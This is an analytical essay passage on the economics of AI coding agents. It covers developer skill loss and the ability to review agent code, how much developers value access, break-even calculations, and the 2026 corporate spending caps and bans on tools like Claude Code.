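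### Is it worth keeping the ability to code by hand?

One reason to keep coding skills is that people need them to use AI safely, yet may lose them by using it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision." Tests catch an agent's obvious errors, leaving people to find the subtle ones. That requires understanding how programs fail, which developers have traditionally learned by writing and fixing programs. If new developers don't learn this way, in ten years a firm could have few staff who can check important code, and it couldn't train replacements quickly. Yao adds that people need routine skills where AI makes mistakes or they can't use it, even though losing those skills may look harmless while AI is available and reliable.

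However, some of Anthropic's engineers see AI as a tool that, like a compiler, frees them to think about the product instead of the code. As models improve, a person who writes worse code than the agent may also become less likely to find its mistakes, however much they practise. Automated tests and other models could do more of the checking, while people check whether the finished product does what customers need. One engineer at Anthropic said that worrying about "getting rusty" assumes coding will go back to how it was.

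The two sides disagree partly about whether a skilled person will still be able to find the errors that AI leaves, and whether people need to write code regularly to stay good at reading it or could keep that ability by reviewing. Balepur and colleagues found that students who already knew more about web programming understood the agent's code better, which supports keeping that knowledge but not necessarily continuing to code by hand. None of these experiments measured whether developers who still code by hand catch more of an agent's mistakes than those who have stopped. A firm could test this by planting errors in agents' changes and seeing which reviewers find them.

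The answer also depends on how much damage a mistake could do. A developer building a private dashboard can run it to see whether it works, but someone responsible for a payment system may not find a fault until it has cost customers money. That gives them more reason to keep people who can read the code closely.

### How skill loss raises the cost of losing AI

When developers lose access to AI, the harm from their lack of skill depends on how long AI is unavailable and how quickly they can catch up.

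Suppose three developers each produce twice as much with AI as they would have if they had never adopted it, and then lose access to it. The first has kept all their skills. The second is out of practice, so their output starts 20% below the never-adopted level and recovers steadily over four weeks. The third learned the job with agents, so their output starts 60% below that level and takes 26 weeks to catch up.

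| Developer | Loss on the first day | Average loss over 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their skills | 50% | 50% |
| Out of practice | 60% | 52% |
| Never learned to code unaided | 80% | 73% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why skills that were never learned are a greater concern than skills that have faded. Over 12 weeks, the second developer loses about one day of their normal output with AI because they are out of practice, while the third loses about 14 days because they never learned the skills. A firm that hires mostly people like the third developer would have trouble during a long period without AI, even if its experienced staff recovered quickly.

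Skill can also matter when a developer loses only the newest model. An older model makes more mistakes, so the developer has to check its work more closely and finish more of it by hand. Sorting out a change that an agent left unfinished also takes skill, mostly in debugging, where Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind.

### Ways to keep skills

Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do a task by hand, even though they know Claude could do it, to maintain their skills. Nobody appears to have measured whether this works, how much practice it takes, or which skills it preserves.

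The output lost to practice is easier to estimate. Suppose the developer who is out of practice codes by hand for four hours every two weeks, 5% of their working time, and that this is enough to keep their skills. Because they work half as fast during those hours, they give up 2.5% of their output, or about six and a half working days a year. In return, they lose less output whenever AI is down. Claude Code's official downtime took up at most about 2.4% of a full-time user's working time, so practicing would have saved at most about 0.24% of their output, a tenth of what they gave up.

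So the practice would be hard to justify as insurance against outages. Even in a 12-week withdrawal, this developer would lose only the one extra day. The practice would make up for the time it takes if AI were unavailable for about a quarter of working time, or if it raised the developer's output with AI by about 2.6%, for instance by helping them catch more errors. The case is stronger for junior developers, who stand to lose much more by never learning, though they would probably need more than four hours a fortnight. Working by hand during an outage is also practice, and takes no extra time if the developer has no other tool to switch to.

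Developers may find it hard to stick to a ban on AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruiting platform and checked screen recordings. A manager who sets aside an afternoon for coding by hand may need to turn the AI tools off.

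Developers can also keep using AI but change how they use it. In the Trio trial, those who asked for explanations learned about as much as those without AI, but two of the three approaches associated with good scores took 24 minutes on average, about the same as working by hand. This suggests that developers who want to learn might have to give up much of the time AI saves. Balepur and colleagues found that students understood their code less well if they pasted in the task description as a prompt or accepted the agent's edits automatically, and better if the agent wrote simpler code. Reviewing each edit might help, but students in that experiment weren't randomly assigned to do so.

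Another approach is to build tools that withhold complete solutions. Anthropic points to the learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT, but its account of the Trio trial includes no evidence on how well they work. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 54 students that compared an unrestricted assistant with two tools that withheld complete solutions. One of the two, the AI Cosmos system, also let students run and debug their code. Its users made the largest learning gains, whether they started with lower or higher scores. Each group had only about 18 people, and the trial tested students taking lessons, not developers at work.

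*Agents That Teach* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary development. It uses the term "knowledge debt" for changes made by an agent that the developer doesn't fully understand, and proposes agents that help developers learn while they work. These agents would cause some interruptions, which many developers use agents to avoid.

Schools and employers can also allow AI use but test people without it. Yao cites a committee at MIT that suggested allowing unrestricted AI on assignments in courses where the main assessment bars it, which would give students a reason to learn from the assignments. Employers could test job applicants without AI, and test experienced staff once a year on a few tasks without it. Comparing the results of heavy and light AI users over several years would also provide some of the missing evidence on whether developers' skills fade.

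## What is access worth, and will firms work without it?

Developers who keep all their skills can still lose half their output when they lose access to AI, so they and their employers both have reason to pay for it. In surveys, developers value access highly. It is harder to tell how much employers value it, because many firms limited spending on AI coding tools in 2026 but kept buying them.

### What developers say they would give up

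Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, phrasing the question in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. If those answers are right and nobody has become dependent on AI, losing it would reduce the value of their work by 29% to 50%.

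One question asked how many months people would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, and another asked what fraction of that value they would have delivered. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the second, but METR found a sizeable gap between the two sets of answers.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. For an engineer earning $180,000 a year, that is $4,350. METR considers this weak evidence. It had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate each person's base pay from their employer and location, and has only partly checked those estimates. The answers also varied widely, and some people said they would give up more than their entire estimated pay.

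A more basic problem is that the employer bears most of the loss, since an engineer whose output halves for a month usually still gets a full salary. The 29% may therefore reflect how much people dislike working by hand or fear a bad performance review. Income also matters less to people the more of it they have, so a well-paid engineer may be more willing than a doctoral student to give up 29% of it.

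METR describes the figure both as what people would pay to keep AI and as their willingness to accept its loss. These amounts can differ a lot, because people can pay only what they have but can demand any amount as compensation.

The respondents were also far from a random sample. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while the rate was much higher among METR's own staff and contacts. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew that developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their own gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more questions about value. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

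Most developers pay far less for AI than $4,350 a month. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, used about $1,000 of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, but paid each company only $100 on their generous plans for individuals. This is consistent with the survey, since people pay the asking price even when they would be willing to pay much more.

### Taking the tools away for real

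METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents lose their AI tools for a month, asking employers what they would accept, and asking workers about other tools. If people would also give up 29% of their salary to keep their calendar, we would learn little about AI from the figure.

Economists have a standard way to ask people what something is worth to them with real money at stake. Each developer names the smallest payment they would accept to go a month without AI, and the researchers then draw an offer at random. Suppose a developer names $4,000. If the offer is $6,000, the developer receives $6,000 and goes without AI. If it is $2,000, the developer keeps the tools and receives nothing. Developers do best by answering honestly, because naming too high a figure could make them miss an offer they would have accepted, and naming too low a figure could leave them without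 AI for less than it is worth to them.

This method would also help with the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. A developer who hates working by hand could take part and name a very high figure, which would be useful data. However, the people who lost access would mostly be those who had asked for little, so their loss of output would probably understate everyone else's. Paying 30 people an average of $5,000 each to give up access would cost $150,000. Employers would also have to agree, since they would lose output.

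### How much a tool has to add

An AI tool pays for itself if the extra output is worth more than the tool costs. Let V be the monthly value of what a developer would produce without AI, c the monthly cost of the tool, and U the uplift. The extra output is worth (U − 1) × V, so the firm breaks even when

U − 1 = c/V

If a developer's output without AI is worth $20,000 a month, a tool that costs $1,500 a month has to raise it by 7.5% to pay for itself, an uplift of 1.075x. The table applies this rule to Uber's and Apple's spending limits and to usage at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The table assumes 21 working days a month.

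| Monthly cost | What it represents | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Uber's limit for one tool | 7.5% |
| $2,100 | $100 a day, the lowest limit Apple has considered | 10.5% |
| $3,000 | Uber's limit for two tools | 15% |
| $4,200 | $200 a day, Apple's limit for some engineers | 21% |
| $6,300 | $300 a day, Apple's earlier limit | 31.5% |
| $50,400 | $2,400 a day, OpenAI's median researcher | 252% |

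The $20,000 is an assumption, and doubling it would halve every percentage in the last column. Many engineers at large technology firms are worth more than that to their employer. Willison cites median yearly compensation of $330,000 for Uber's engineers in the United States and calculates that Uber's limit for two tools is about 11% of that. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants an engineer paid $500,000 to use $250,000 of tokens a year, according to Fortune (2026). If that engineer's output without AI is worth exactly their pay, AI would have to raise it by 50% to cover the cost of the tokens.

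The table also assumes that developers use their whole allowance, though most of them probably use less. It leaves out other costs, such as the time colleagues spend reviewing extra code. The gain also has to be in finished work that somebody values, and a firm may need to produce far more than 7.5% extra code to get 7.5% more of that work.

At list prices, OpenAI's researchers would need an uplift of about 3.5x, more than Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x for Anthropic's engineers. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. If running them cost a quarter of the list price, the uplift needed would fall to 1.63x. However, if OpenAI is short of computing capacity and turns away customers who would pay full price, the opportunity cost of its researchers' use is close to the list price.

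Once a developer depends on an AI tool, the firm may do better by keeping it even if the developer would have produced more without ever using AI. Suppose the developer's output would be worth $20,000 a month if they had never adopted AI, but only $17,000 if they lost it now. A tool that costs $1,500 a month is then worth keeping as long as output with it exceeds $18,500. A firm's continued purchases of an AI tool may therefore be evidence only that stopping is expensive.

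A firm that takes a tool away can also lose staff. If the engineer who said they would give up $4,350 a month to keep AI meant it, withdrawing a $1,500 tool would leave them worse off by nearly three times what their employer saves, and a rival could recruit them by offering access.

### The restrictions of 2026

Many of the limits followed a change in how providers charge. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a Financial Times interview with the head of a small company that Anthropic moved to token billing in May. The company's spending rose sevenfold on the first day. Its staff probably didn't change how they worked overnight, so the new price explains most of the jump.

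Uber's chief technology officer said in April 2026 that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year. Willison points out that Uber must have set that budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. On 2 June, Bloomberg reported in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) that Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each AI coding tool. The limit applies only to coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. Employees can track their spending on a dashboard and ask permission to exceed the limit, according to Lung (2026) in *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*, a longer version of Bloomberg's report.

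On 24 June, Citi disabled Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in response to a switch from subscriptions to usage-based billing that month. This account comes from Nolan (2026), *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets*, which summarises 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive*, a report based on leaked emails and chats from several companies. Citi told staff that the disabled models used far more credits per interaction than others and were the main cause of its rising consumption. It recommended GPT-5.3-Codex for simple questions and generating code, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for decisions about a system's structure. The product involved may have been GitHub Copilot, which moved to credits on 1 June.

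Since 1 October, head office at Accenture, a consulting firm, has paid for only $29 of Claude use per person per month, and employees have to find a project or team to pay for anything above that. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026), 404 Media's original report of 15 October, describes the internal announcement of the change. A premium plan includes $250 of tokens a week, but many employees don't have one. One person who was building an AI product for several clients normally used $500 to $1,000 a month. Another said they had lost access altogether.

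Accenture told Forbes that reports of a firm monthly limit were "incorrect" and that the $29 illustrated one part of its funding approach, according to Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*. Both accounts can be true, because the $29 limits only what head office pays, and a project with money can pay for more. But a consultant whose project won't pay does face a limit.

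Apple lowered the daily limit on AI spending for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October to save money, and it plans further cuts that could bring some teams down to $100. Apple still wants its staff to use AI more in their work. Bloomberg's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026), published on 5 November, bases this account on unnamed people who knew of the change.

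*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that AT&T, Meta and Walmart have also limited some employees' use. These firms spend unusually large amounts on AI. Among customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, the median customer spent $136 a year on AI for each employee, one at the 90th percentile about $7,300, and one at the 99th almost $90,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Uber's limit for a single tool comes to $18,000 a year. The Ramp figures are averages over all of a company's staff, though, and engineers use far more AI than most of their colleagues.

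### Why a firm can limit a tool it can't do without

The break-even rule compares using AI with not using it at all, but a firm setting a limit is deciding whether to buy a little more or a little less. The tool's average value can be high even when the last few hundred dollars of tokens add almost nothing. Suppose a developer's output depends on AI spending as follows.

| Monthly AI spending | Value of output | Value left after paying for AI |
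|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $500 | $26,000 | $25,500 |
| $1,500 | $29,000 | $27,500 |
| $3,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 |
| $6,000 | $30,500 | $24,500 |

A firm that spends $6,000 a month on AI increases its output by 52.5%, well above the 30% it needs to break even, and is $4,500 a month better off than without AI. It would do better still if it limited spending to $1,500, which would save $4,500 and reduce output by only $1,500, or 5%. Removing the tool after that would reduce output by another 31% and leave the firm $7,500 a month worse off.

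Token billing alone could make the firm introduce that limit. Under a flat subscription, extra requests cost the firm nothing, so it gains from letting developers use $6,000 worth of tokens to produce the last $500 of output. Once it pays for each token, those requests lose money, so the firm cuts back even though the tool works as well as before.

Fortune (2026) reported that one firm interviewed by UBS, a bank, saw its monthly Anthropic bill grow from $20,000 in December to nearly $1 million in July. The firm told UBS "we're not throttling back" because it didn't want people to stop using the tool, but it had begun to send alerts when spending passed a monthly threshold.

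A single spending limit for everyone can lose a firm money if developers' needs differ. Suppose one developer is moving an old system to a new programming language, and another $3,000 of tokens would produce $8,000 of work. Enforcing the limit would lose the firm $5,000. Uber lets people ask for more in such cases. Under Accenture's system, a project manager decides, and can compare the bill with what the client is paying.

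### Low returns or waste?

Some people see the limits as a sign that AI coding tools aren't worth their cost, and others see the limits as a normal effort to reduce waste. The best evidence for the pessimistic view comes from Uber, where an executive has said that the benefits are hard to find.

In May, shortly before news of the limit, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast that it was "very hard to draw a line" from the company's AI usage figures to "25% more useful consumer features". *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) describes him as saying that AI wasn't yielding clear productivity gains for its cost.

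Macdonald's remark is compatible with a tool that pays for itself. At $20,000 of output a month, a 7.5% gain would cover the limit for one tool, and that is less than a third of the 25% he was looking for. Few companies could detect a 7.5% rise in useful features, because features differ in size and teams change their plans. He also said the link might become clearer over the coming quarters and years. But Uber hasn't shown that the gain exists.

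Uber's other actions suggest that it values the tools. Its spokesperson described the limits as a way to "responsibly encourage" the use of agents. The company also said in May that it would hire more slowly than planned because of the benefits of using AI internally, though firms have other reasons to slow hiring and may find AI a convenient explanation. Before the limits, individual engineers were spending $500 to $2,000 a month, according to Stocktwits' *UBER Stock Drops*. A limit of $1,500 would affect only those near the top of that range, and they could switch to a second tool.

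There was waste to remove. Amazon ranked employees on a leaderboard by how many tokens they used, and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews, so staff had a reason to use tokens on work that didn't need them. Both companies have since dropped their leaderboards. 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* describes a recording in which Accenture staff discussed how to stop non-technical workers from using tokens on jobs such as turning PDFs into slides. According to ITPro, leaked meeting notes suggest that Accenture wants to cut unnecessary use while still giving engineers plenty of tokens.

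The best measurements of output inside companies are consistent with both views. Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues after firms adopted agents. If a developer's output is worth $20,000 a month, a 12% gain would justify spending up to $2,400 a month, which covers one tool at Uber's limit but not two. The comparison is rough because the firms in the study probably spent much less per head than Uber.

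The waste explanation fits the evidence better, since none of these companies set its limit near zero for engineers who could show a need. But a limit reflects only what a firm thinks of the last dollars it was spending, not whether the average return is 10% or 100%. A large firm could learn more by randomly assigning teams limits of $750, $1,500 or $3,000 and comparing how much finished work each group delivers over several months. If the teams with $3,000 delivered no more than those with $750, the firm would know it could cut further.

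### Cheaper models and second suppliers

Firms that want to spend less usually keep the tool and change the model. Fortune reported in September that customers were moving to cheaper, simpler models. It also reported that OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and that Anthropic had announced price cuts in August.

Switching to an older model saves a firm money only if the output its developer loses is worth less than the difference in price. Suppose the newest model costs $1,500 a month, an older one costs $300, and the developer's output with the newest is worth $29,000 a month. The older model saves $1,200, or about 4% of that output. Hua's results suggest that going back one version reduces output by about 2%, which would make switching worthwhile, but they don't rule out a loss of 9%, which would not. On a task like the one in METR's pilot, where going back several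 versions meant a loss of 45%, the firm would lose far more than it saved.

The answer can differ from task to task, so some firms use model routing, in which software sends easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to a powerful model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a complaint that many companies use Claude Opus for everything, even writing emails. Routing can lose money if the software misjudges a request. If a developer costs $20,000 a month, an hour of their time is worth about $119, roughly the token cost of ten $12 tasks. A router that saves $10 on a task but wastes 15 minutes of the developer's time loses the firm about $20.

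Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another way to cut costs. The Inquirer describes Chinese ones as a cheaper alternative to the leading American products. It quotes Hassan El Mghari of Together AI as saying that many companies, shocked by their bills, have stopped rewarding heavy use. Together AI supplies developers with open-weight models, so it stands to gain if they switch. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers also guards against outages.

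A second supplier protects a firm against losing access to one company's models. When Fable 5 was suspended in June, the US government cited national security (Alencar, 2026, *Trump ban on AI access to foreign users forces Anthropic to suspend models*). A firm that also had a contract with OpenAI or Google could have moved its hardest work there within the day. Uber's separate allowance for each tool also gives engineers a reason to learn two of them. The protection is weaker if both tools run on the same company's models, as Cursor and Claude Code can.

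Some firms replace one supplier with another. Microsoft reduced its use of Claude in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Microsoft reduces its reliance on Claude*, and ITPro reports that it removed access to Claude Code because of the cost. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so its engineers could switch to the company's own coding agent. Amazon's earlier ban on rival coding agents was similar, and neither company was asking its engineers to write code by hand.

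### Who bars AI coding tools?

The banks that have removed Claude have done so only for some staff or in some places. *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* (Crosman, 2026) reports that JPMorganChase took Claude off the list of approved AI tools for its Hong Kong staff in June 2026, and that Goldman Sachs made a similar move in April. *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes JPMorgan's decision to licensing terms. A bank may remove a tool for this reason even if it values the tool highly, since extra output doesn't justify breaking a supplier's contract.

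Goldman later reserved Claude Code for engineers under new internal guidance, State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026) reported in November. In July, Goldman's technology chief had praised the tools that traders were building with coding agents. In the terms of the earlier sections, bankers who lose an agent give up work they had not done before they had it, while engineers become slower at the work the firm hired them for.

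These restrictions haven't stopped large banks from buying AI. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reported in November that, according to Anthropic, the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 all use Claude. That group almost certainly includes JPMorganChase and Citi. Anthropic sells Claude and made the claim at the time of its stock market listing, and "use" could mean anything from one team to the whole bank.

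Some open-source projects have gone further and refused code written with AI. In April 2024 the council that runs Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, adopted a similar rule in June 2025. QEMU's contributors have to certify that they have the right to submit their code, and its maintainers doubted that anyone could certify this for AI output while its legal status was unsettled. QEMU does let contributors use AI for research and debugging, as long as the code they submit includes none of its output.

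Better models weaken the objection about quality, but questions remain about who owns the code and whether a contributor can vouch for its origin. A company can also handle legal doubts in ways a volunteer project can't, for instance by negotiating a contract that requires the supplier to cover copyright claims.

A ban also harms a volunteer project less than it would harm a company. Few volunteer projects have to deliver a feature by a set date, and nobody's salary depends on how fast the work goes. A ban is more likely to hurt a project by driving away contributors. METR found developers who turned down paid work because they would have to do half of it without AI, and such people have even less reason to do unpaid work without it.
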